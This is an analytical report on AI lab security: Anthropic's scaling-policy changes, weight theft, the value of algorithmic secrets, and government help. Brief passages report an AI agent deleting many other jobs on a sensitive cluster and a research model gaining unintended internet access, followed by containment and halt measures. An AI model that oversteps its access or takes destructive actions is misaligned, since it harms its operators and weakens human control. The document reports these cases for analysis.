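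Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer whose model speeds up research should be able to argue that stealing the weights would not make even teams backed by the strongest states much more dangerous. It should be able to argue the same about malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic excluded such insiders in 2025 and now includes them only in its advice to the industry. The wording about SL4 is the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

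### Whether RAND's judgement supports the move

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is that if one company pauses development to build strong safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

In an announcement the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had been slow to act and that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It argued that the old policy's stronger safeguards might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an illustration, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

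The quotation is accurate, but it refers to a different security level. Anthropic had moved a standard of roughly SL4 out of its own commitments, and RAND did not call SL4 impossible. RAND expected SL4 to require specialised hardware and extra layers of security, and to slow staff down, but it left out measures that needed novel research. The report was nearly two years old when Anthropic quoted it.

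There is some reason to bring in SL5, because in version 2.2 Anthropic thought that a model able to accelerate AI research might need more than ASL-4. Such a model could well attract a top-priority operation, which SL4 isn't designed to stop. Full protection would then require SL5, which no company could provide. But by that reasoning SL4 is also too weak as a recommendation, since Anthropic wants developers to be able to argue that even the strongest states would gain little from theft. RAND's remark supports the claim that full protection was out of reach, but it doesn't justify giving up a commitment to the partial protection of SL4.

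The argument from collective action has a similar gap. If OpenAI and Google adopted SL4 tomorrow, Anthropic would still need the same hardware and extra layers to reach it, though it would no longer fall behind its competitors while it did the work. Falling behind is a real consideration, but it doesn't determine whether SL4 is possible.

Theft is also a collective problem because a state that wants a frontier model can steal it from whichever company protects its model worst. If several companies have equally good models, heavy protection at only one of them achieves little. This may be the best reason to treat SL4 as an industry-wide matter, though it doesn't hold when one company has a model that the others can't match.

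Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has been more open about what stronger security would require. When that version came out, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could plausibly protect the weights from state-backed programmes in that time only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should slow down like that by itself.

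This is a stronger defence than the quotation from RAND. It is also a bigger concession, because it implies that a company might reach that level of security if it gave up enough speed. Karnofsky also called ASL-3's effect on security a mixture of success and failure. The standard had produced a concerted effort across the company, but much of it went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave. People at Anthropic had also interpreted the standard differently, some in a way that was achievable but not very ambitious, and others in a way that was ambitious but not reasonably achievable.

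### The argument over the new policy

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of version 3.0 by the researchers Williams and Freund, who were giving their own views. They write that Anthropic weakened its commitments about future security but did not change its existing safeguards. They were most worried that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, which they think makes it more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks.

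They also point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, so in principle the whole policy had always depended on what others did. But Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't keep up, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

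In several of their criticisms, they take Anthropic's reasoning at face value and ask why it didn't go further. If only regulation can solve the collective problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Anthropic could also have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding targets it sets for itself. Such a promise would suit security well, because a company controls its spending even when it can't control whether an attack succeeds. Version 2.2 had included an expected share of staff for ASL-3, but Anthropic later described the detailed requirements in its earlier policies as overly rigid.

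Williams and Freund hope that other companies will copy Anthropic's new forms of public reporting, but they worry that some may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding new ones. They also note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Even so, they came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it would not honour. They also valued a new commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when the cost is comparable.

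They also summarise Karnofsky's argument that the old policy discouraged honest assessments. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to introduce very costly safeguards or stop work, so it had an incentive to find that its models fell just short. Karnofsky argues that the company's assessments should become franker if the policy requires less of it after such a finding.

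### The Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It published the first with the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. Theft of model weights has no rating of its own, and the main passages about it are in the appendices.

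There Anthropic repeats the exclusions for states that specifically target it, for the ten or so groups with state-level resources, and for insiders with access. In May 2025, version 2.2 had excluded these attackers because the models offered them too little. Nine months later, Anthropic also conceded that it had not built the defences to stop them, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Describing the gap as one of investment fits Anthropic's earlier view that the safeguards were achievable better than it fits the word "impossible" in its announcement.

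Anthropic lists ten security controls. A second employee has to approve access to the weights. Staff computers run only software approved in advance, and people with privileged cloud accounts have to prove their identity again every hour. If someone steals valid login details, the systems should still reject requests from outside approved networks. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. RAND associates such limits with SL4 but wants them in hardware, whereas Anthropic describes limits in the network.

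Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and discusses theft in Appendix 6.4. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) focused on the company raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to a cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 still covers criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days. The blog also reports Anthropic as saying that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets "that bar".

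ASL-3 isn't designed to stop attackers listed as out of scope, but a company could leave states out of its standard and still stop most state attackers. When Anthropic writes that it doesn't meet the bar, it concedes that its actual defences fall short. Neither statement is an admission that Anthropic can't stop state hackers, because a company that falls short of a standard may still defeat many attacks.

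How much Anthropic conceded depends on what the bar is. It is probably roughly SL4, because Anthropic's Risk Reports compare its safeguards with its own recommendations for the industry, and it recommends roughly that level against well-resourced attackers. In that case, Anthropic can't claim to stop most of the routine operations of the leading states. That is a bigger concession than Amodei's in 2023, when he thought Anthropic could hold out against a less determined state. If the bar is instead reliable protection against any state, the statement adds little to RAND's 2024 judgment that nobody could reach SL5.

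Anthropic's statements about its own security are more reliable than its statements about its competitors' security. It can't inspect Google's or OpenAI's networks, and its own shortfall looks more ordinary if they share it.

The commentary also relays three reasons why Anthropic expects protection to get harder:

- It is adding computers from several providers, some of which have weaker security than others.
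- Attackers gain more from better models than defenders do, at least at first.
- As Anthropic checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

Anthropic is partly responsible for the first, because it decides how fast to expand and with whom. The last is a side effect of defences that are worth having. Both would make protection more expensive, but neither is a fixed limit on what a company can protect.

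Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also reports that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions and treats states as beyond their scope. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz considers this inadequate because of Model 2, a system somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably the best model in the world and that its theft would be extremely bad. Keeping the model internal prevents misuse by customers but not theft. If it is the best, a thief could not get an equally good model from a less careful competitor, so the argument that one company's security achieves little alone would be weak in this case.

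The August report also describes some failures against opponents much weaker than a state. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw and obtained a key to several models. They had access to one restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks before Anthropic found out, and Anthropic then cut them off within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get any weights, so the incident is poor evidence about weight theft.

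In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not monitoring ran AI agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic discovered the problem only because one agent deleted many other jobs. Its later review of AI activity still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters. A dishonest insider could exploit the same gap, although this monitoring is separate from the system for detecting hackers.

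*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* again lists ten controls and blacks out the caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. The company has a good reason to withhold this information, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers. As a result, though, outsiders know that the controls have gaps but cannot judge how serious they are.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic says both companies adopted these broadly similar policies within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had similar policies, and California, New York and the European Union had drawn on such frameworks in their rules.

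The companies differ more in how they report on themselves. Anthropic was the only frontier developer Williams and Freund found that set out in a structured way why it had decided to proceed despite the risks. This may largely explain why Anthropic has conceded more in writing. A company that has to report regularly on its gaps will end up admitting some that a company without such reports could leave undisclosed.

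OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

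These measures are mainly meant to keep models from getting out. They should also make theft harder, because weights are harder to steal from machines with no route to the internet, but they don't show which attackers OpenAI could stop. The pause also provides some evidence about how much a company loses by slowing down, since a leading company stopped its most important work for eleven days and stayed among the leaders. However, eleven days is much shorter than the years Karnofsky thought protection against states might take.

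### Anthropic's S-1

A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if the filing contains a misleading statement or leaves out something important, so a company has a stronger reason to be accurate in an S-1 than in a podcast or a voluntary policy. That liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of in the risk factors section. A general warning there that hackers might steal a company's technology is therefore weak evidence of how likely a theft is, and a specific statement about the company's own position is more informative.

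Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, as long as automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase.

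The statement affects how strong Anthropic's security should be by its own standards, though it isn't about security. The threshold grew out of the one for dramatic acceleration in version 2.2. Under that version, Anthropic would have needed at least ASL-4 security for a model that could cause such acceleration, unless it used the escape clause in the footnote. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry at this threshold. Its own plan consists of security research, fuller logging, better testing of its models and safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review.

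This filing makes Karnofsky's argument about incentives look stronger. Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that it had met a threshold. It would have had good reason to delay if the declaration had still obliged it to keep state attackers out, and the removal of that duty made the declaration easier. Anthropic has now told investors that it has reached the stage at which its policy recommends protection against states, three months after reporting that neither it nor any other frontier developer had that protection.

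## The claim that a $100 million secret can fit in a few lines of code

Anthropic's policies and risk reports are mainly about the theft of model weights. Amodei discussed algorithmic secrets in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank. CFR titled the transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. CFR's president, Mike Froman, asked him what Anthropic had recommended to the White House for its AI plan.

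Amodei said that the AI companies' algorithmic secrets included "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, and added that "they may be succeeding". He asked the government for help against industrial espionage, which he said China was known for. His other two security requests were that the government keep its controls on exporting advanced chips and continue testing models for dangers such as biological weapons.

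He had already told Patel in 2023 that some of Anthropic's secrets came down to a few lines of code. In 2025 he added a dollar figure and conceded that thieves might already have some such secrets. He was talking about American companies in general, and his "may" leaves open whether he knew of a suspicious case or couldn't rule one out. His 2023 answer about weights was firmer, but it was a prediction, while the 2025 remark was about thefts that might already be under way.

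### The price

Amodei didn't explain where the $100 million came from, but a figure he gave earlier in the talk makes it possible to test. He said the cost of producing a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year because developers keep finding more efficient methods. If, purely for illustration, 20 equal improvements produced a year's fall, each would divide the cost by the twentieth root of four, or about 1.07, which is a cut of about 6.7%. On a training budget of $1.5 billion, that would save about $100 million.

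Real improvements vary in size. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei measured them as compute multipliers, where a multiplier of 2 means that a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same ability. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. The table shows the training budget at which each multiplier saves $100 million, and how long the whole field would take to make the same gain if costs fell fourfold each year.

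| Compute multiplier | Share of cost saved | Budget on which it saves $100 million | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (one of 20 equal steps) | 6.7% | $1.5 billion | 18 days |
| 1.2 | 16.7% | $600 million | 7 weeks |
| 2 | 50% | $200 million | 6 months |
| 10 | 90% | $111 million | 20 months |

When Amodei spoke, these were large budgets. He had written in the essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, even a tenfold multiplier would have saved only $27 million. So his $100 million figure makes sense only for larger models, or for a method that a company uses in many training runs.

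AI budgets have since grown large enough to make a $100 million secret plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in 2023. The $1.5 billion in the example is less than 4% of that annual total, though the total covers more than training. Better ways of running models are also valuable. Amodei told ChinaTalk that in some weeks Anthropic made running its models about 20% more efficient, which would save $100 million on an annual bill of $600 million.

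Amodei wrote in the essay that the fourfold figure is a guess, and it may include cheaper hardware, which nobody can steal as code. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, based on the falling prices of open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. At that rate, each of the 20 steps would save $80 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold. Across that range, each step would save about $50 million to $270 million, so the price doesn't depend much on the accuracy of Amodei's guess.

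The claim depends more on how much of the progress comes from methods that fit in a few lines. Epoch AI suspects that most of it may come from better training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes a test of this idea. The experimenters trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public data sets, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. They then compared how much computing power each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

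The recipes alone improved by a factor of about 1.24 a year. If that gain came from 20 equal steps, each would save about $16 million on the same $1.5 billion budget, far below Amodei's $100 million. The experiment probably understates what recipes are worth to a frontier developer, because the models were tiny and some changes help only in large ones. Some data secrets are also short. A rule for filtering web pages may fit in a few lines even though the filtered pages fill many terabytes.

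A finding that DeepMind published shows how valuable a short secret can be. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei, advised putting more of a growing computing budget into making a model larger than into training it on more data. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule that fits in one sentence. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the change made training 3.7 times as efficient at the computing budgets of 2023, although they are unsure how closely developers had followed the old advice. That gain would save 73% of the cost, so it would be worth at least $100 million on any budget above about $137 million.

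Amodei's price of $100 million is plausible for the better secrets of the richest companies, but too high for a typical secret. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and found that most had raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and that a handful accounted for most of the gains. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips, have also set records with short changes to the model's architecture or training procedure. Gundlach warns in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the contest doesn't capture effects that depend on scale and that it suffers from benchmark hacking.

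### The size

Ten lines of code, at 80 characters each, take up about 800 bytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, more than a billion times as much. If a company limits outbound data from its protected systems to one megabyte a second, stealing the weights takes about 11.6 days, while stealing the ten lines takes less than a millisecond.

Tightening the limit doesn't help. To make the ten lines take 11.6 days to send, the company would have to limit outgoing data to about one byte every 21 minutes, and at that speed an ordinary 50-kilobyte email would take two years. Monitoring traffic doesn't help either. A terabyte of outgoing data is unusual enough to set off an alarm, but the ten lines are only 800 bytes and would fit inside almost any message or web request.

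Limits on outgoing data therefore protect weights well but do almost nothing to protect ideas. Karnofsky said that much of Anthropic's effort on ASL-3 went into such limits. Some of the company's other controls do protect ideas from hackers. For example, allowing only approved software on staff computers makes it harder for an outsider to read the company's code or messages. But these controls don't stop a researcher from leaking a method, because researchers have to be able to read the methods they use and can remember ten lines of code.

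Employees can therefore also carry ideas out in their heads, and no network control can prevent that. A departing employee whose password has been cancelled still knows that model size and data should grow in step. In answer to a question at CFR, Amodei said Anthropic often talked to the national security community when it worried about attacks by "human means, insider threat", as well as digital ones. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other leading firms have introduced strict counterintelligence training, including warnings about honeypots, the use of seduction to recruit or compromise someone. Such training may make staff harder to approach, but it depends on the judgement of everyone who knows the secret.

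### What a thief could gain

The $100 million is what a method saves its owner. A thief may get much less from it, partly because a few lines of code don't include the experience of making them work. Training methods depend on settings, such as how much the weights change after each batch of data, and a good method with the wrong settings can look like a bad one. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a model with one older method of adjusting weights once the batches got large. They note that other researchers had almost closed the gap between that method and its successor by finding the right settings.

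Published recipes can cause trouble too. Training became unstable when the experimenters at Dwarkesh Podcast applied GPT-3's recipe to one of the public data sets. Companies don't get consistent results even from their own methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the main developers' models, after adjusting for developer and release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned computing power into benchmark scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that gap reflects models built for different purposes, but it suggests that having a company's methods doesn't guarantee an efficient model.

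This protects a secret better from amateurs than from rival developers, who have their own experienced staff. The right settings are often short too, so a thief can take them along with the code. A stolen recipe probably also works without its owner's data. In the podcast's experiment, adding the separate effects of recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better recipe mostly helped whichever data set was used.

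A capable rival might also find the same method without stealing it, because the results a company advertises show competitors what to look for, even if the company hides how the method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, and showed that it did better when it had more time to think. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how this gave competitors an immediate reason to try the same approach. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the preview, and Amodei wrote that it essentially replicated o1.

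R1 isn't a clear case of rediscovery, because reports at the time accused DeepSeek of distilling an American model, and Amodei took no position on them. Some advantages also appear to last. Mertens and colleagues found that differences between companies explained 14–18% of the variation in performance, after accounting for computing power and field-wide progress. They concluded that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. But those differences include good data and skilled engineering as well as secret methods, so the finding can't show how much a thief could have copied.

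If a rival would have found the method anyway, stealing it saves only the time the rival would have needed to find it. By the table's rough figures, one of the 20 equal steps is worth $100 million to a company with a $1.5 billion budget but represents just 18 days of the field's normal progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability halves about every two months, and at that pace the same step represents about six days. On Amodei's figures, a thief who took all 20 steps would gain a year, and one who kept stealing could stay close behind the leader indefinitely.

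A method usually stays useful much longer than it stays secret. Developers still build on the Transformer, the model design that Google researchers published in 2017, and a training improvement can keep saving money until something replaces it. The same percentage saving is also worth more as budgets grow. Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a 6.7% saving that lasted two years would be worth about four times as much in the second year as in the first.

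Computing power is a harder obstacle for most thieves. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it displaced. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest standard and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that the advantage had grown to several hundredfold at the computing budgets of 2023. That figure is very uncertain because the models they trained were far smaller, but the advantage clearly grows with computing power. A thief with few chips therefore gets only a small part of the benefit that the owner gets from methods like this.

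Mertens and colleagues also found that computing power explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Company methods mattered more for making small models efficient. The study leaves out reasoning models and uses outside estimates of the computing power behind many private models, although the pattern held when the researchers dropped those estimates. The finding fits Amodei's argument at CFR, where he put chip controls first because he thought whoever has more chips gets a better model, however efficient the methods become.

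The states that most worry Amodei have many more chips than a criminal gang would. In January 2025 he repeated reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many. A multiplier of 1.07 across DeepSeek's chips would be equivalent to adding about 3,600 more, which would cost about $72 million at that price. If export controls kept DeepSeek from buying them, the method would be worth more to it than that, so Amodei's figure of $100 million is about right for a rival of this kind.

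### Dividing up the knowledge

A company can do little to slow the spread of an idea once someone has it, so the main defence is to tell fewer people. By 2023 Anthropic had begun to compartmentalise, telling staff only the secrets they needed for their own work. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had done something similar early in his career. He wrote a document about what matters most in training a model, such as its size and the quality of its data, and showed it to only a few people. He showed some other documents to almost no one. He had been reading about Leo Szilard, a physicist who kept early discoveries about nuclear energy secret. By 2023 Amodei had not published the training document, but he thought it would no longer tell anyone anything new.

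Compartmentalisation makes a leak smaller, but it doesn't make one less likely unless the company also reduces the number of people who know at least one secret. Suppose a company has 200 researchers and 20 secrets, and each researcher independently has a 1% chance of leaking everything they know. The chance of at least one leak is about 87%. If everyone knows all 20 secrets, a single leak exposes them all, and the expected loss is about 17 secrets. If each researcher knows only two, so that 20 people share each secret, a leak is just as likely, but the expected loss falls to between three and four secrets.

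A company can divide its secrets only so far, because somebody has to combine them in the final training run, and the people who lead that run will know most of them. A hacker who copies the training code may get all the secrets at once, even if each researcher knows only a few, so the company has to divide access to the code too. AI coding tools make this harder, because a tool that can read the entire codebase has access to secrets the company has kept separate. At CFR, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

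Dividing up knowledge also makes research worse, because improvements affect one another. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied together the gains they had measured from separate changes and expected the combination to be 21.7 times as efficient as their LSTM, but it was 7.9 times as efficient. Researchers who can't see their colleagues' methods will make the same mistake, because they test a new idea on an incomplete version of the model and may credit it with a gain that another team's method already provides. Two teams can also spend months on the same discovery without knowing it.

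In the example of 20 equal steps, a company that misses one improvement a year because of its secrecy loses the $100 million that the improvement would have saved on a $1.5 billion budget. It also ends up 18 days behind where it would have been. A leak of one secret might do less damage, because the company can keep using a method after a rival has copied it. Strict secrecy is therefore easiest to justify for the rare large improvements, and many of the small ones may not be worth keeping secret. But a company can't always identify the large ones in time. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with computing power can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers may have discussed it freely before anyone knows its value.

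## The view that the limit is real and governments must help

People who take the companies' statements at face value argue that a company can't fully defend itself against a foreign government, and that only another government has the means to fill the gaps. Anthropic, for example, can cap the flow of data out of its networks, divide up its secrets and warn staff about recruiters, but it can't read a foreign intelligence service's messages to learn which of its researchers the service has approached.

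Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) write in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". Anthropic (2025) had given a reason in a March submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Frontier models are built with computing power that US export controls deny to some countries, so the theft of even one could undermine those controls. The country would then lose more than the company, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on protection.

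The United States may also have little margin for error. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written after DeepSeek's success, cites expert estimates that Chinese AI was only 7–10 months behind American AI. A stolen model could close that gap immediately, at least until the next model came out.

RAND also expects that reaching SL5 will require help from the national security community. It is a more independent source than Anthropic because it sells no AI models, although it does much of its work for the US government and interviewed many people from AI companies.

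### What a government can do that a company cannot

A company usually sees an attack only when it reaches the company's own machines. An intelligence agency can watch the attackers' networks, learn whom they plan to target and sometimes discover a zero-day before they use it. It also sees attempts on many victims, so it may recognise a campaign where each company sees only a few odd logins. The joint warning about Chinese distillation in September 2026, described in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), covered attacks on several competing companies at once. It is only modest evidence of what agencies can add, because distillation passes through the companies' own services, where the companies can look for it themselves.

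The companies can hire some of this expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from US intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin quotes the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. A former CIA officer knows how spies recruit people but loses access to secret reports on leaving the agency, and a company would need those reports to know who is currently targeting it.

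Governments can also investigate people in ways that employers can't. An applicant for a US security clearance has to list foreign contacts, debts and relatives abroad, and lying on the form is a crime. Investigators can check the answers against classified records. A small improvement in each person's reliability makes a large difference across a team. In Nevo's example of 50 trusted employees, raising the chance that each one keeps quiet from 98% to 99.5% would cut the chance of a leak from nearly two-thirds to about 22%, though nobody knows whether vetting works that well.

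The case is weaker for hardware. RAND expects SL4 to need specialised equipment, and a government can inspect factories, ban suppliers and warn buyers about parts that a foreign service has tampered with. But Anthropic now buys so much computing power that it can make demands of chip makers too, though it can't easily get classified information about which suppliers to distrust.

Only governments can lawfully retaliate. A company that finds foreign spies in its network can throw them out and publish the details, but American law forbids it from hacking back, and it can't arrest anyone, impose sanctions or expel diplomats. A government can therefore raise the cost of an attack, which was Amodei's test of good security in 2023, in ways a company can't.

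The threat of retaliation hasn't worked well so far. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) said China's Communist Party treats hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, along with buying data and intercepting it in transit. The conviction of the former Google employee may discourage other insiders, but prosecutors could act only after the theft.

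### What the companies have asked for

In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all answered the White House's call for advice. In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for legislation and Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These documents contain five kinds of request, some of which are more modest than the companies' descriptions of the threat would suggest.

All three companies wanted more threat intelligence. Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies, similar to the centres through which operators of critical infrastructure already share warnings. It also wanted regular cooperation with agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It asked the US to make rivals' AI development a top intelligence priority. OpenAI, in a submission from its vice president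 for global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked for classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese economic espionage. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the government to share more about threats with industry.

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) also asked for legal protection for AI companies when they share threat intelligence and defences against distillation with each other and with the government. Competitors have reason to want this because private agreements between them can look like collusion.

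The companies asked for less vetting than the argument about spies seems to require. Anthropic wanted faster security clearances so that its staff could work with the agencies. OpenAI wanted faster clearances for its facilities so that it could build custom models for national security customers, and said the process can take a year or longer. Both kinds of clearance would involve some vetting, but neither company asked the government to screen everyone with access to model weights. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic recommends compulsory vetting for people who handle the most dangerous pathogens, but lets developers decide how to vet people who handle model weights.

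One likely reason is that US clearances are generally open only to citizens, and AI companies recruit worldwide. In its submission, Google asks agencies to make it easier to hire foreign AI experts. A company that required clearances for its most sensitive work would have to move some of its best researchers off that work.

The requests for shared standards are more technical. Anthropic asked NIST, the US government's standards agency, to write digital and physical security standards for the computer clusters that train and run models. It also wanted standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while the model is running. OpenAI suggested that the US and its allies coordinate their rules on protecting weights and screening staff at data centres abroad. Google preferred standards that develop in the market, and proposed joint research on the security of chips and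 data centres.

Companies can write some standards without government help. *FMF Response* (2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, as developing best practices with its member companies. But standards from NIST would carry more weight with suppliers and could draw on what the intelligence agencies know about real attacks.

The companies asked for little money for their own defences. Anthropic wanted the government to reward good security through its purchasing rules, so that a company with weak defences would lose federal business. Google's joint research would share some costs. OpenAI sought tax credits, loans and government guarantees to build data centres rather than to protect them. In 2026 Anthropic also proposed public spending on software that everyone uses, including enough money for the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as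 many reported flaws, each in under seven days. AI companies run much of the same software, so faster repairs would leave attackers with fewer ways into their systems.

The companies disagreed most about binding rules. In 2025 OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government that would exempt members from state laws on the security of frontier models. As an example of such laws, it cited SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable precautions against sophisticated attackers, so OpenAI was asking for help against spies while seeking an exemption from laws that would require it to guard against them. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

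Anthropic's 2026 framework would impose legal duties on every developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to do the following:

- run a security programme "robust to external and insider threats", on a scale that reflects the damage a theft could do
- test its own defences regularly, covering weights, algorithmic secrets, training systems and insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness it found
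- report any theft of weights within 15 days

Anthropic would also support trials in which government agencies run these tests or take part in them. This is the most direct form of help in any of the documents, because an agency whose job includes attacking foreign networks could show a company weaknesses its own staff had missed.

The duty to resist insiders is broader than Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard, which excludes anyone with access to the systems that process weights. But the framework doesn't specify what level of attacker a developer must be able to stop, although Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 to the industry elsewhere. It proposes fines for skipping tests, not publishing a safety framework or not reporting incidents, but doesn't list weak security as an offence. A company that admitted its security was weak might therefore face no penalty, though it would be penalised for lying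 about it. The 15-day rule doesn't cover algorithmic secrets, so a company could lose a method worth $100 million without having to report it.

By mid-2026 the companies' positions had moved closer together. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all published plans that included independent testing and a US-led body, though they still disagreed about Washington's role. In November Amodei set out further principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that all three companies called for strict limits on the same day in early December. These appeals were about controlling AI as a whole, so they don't show that OpenAI or Google now wants a binding security standard.

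### What governments have done

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reproduced it with comments. The plan opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. It recommended that the defence, homeland security and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also proposed a centre for sharing warnings about AI security threats, and standards for high-security data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the security coordination and noted that many of the recommendations reflected the company's own submission. However, the plan's recommendations put no legal duty on developers to protect their weights.

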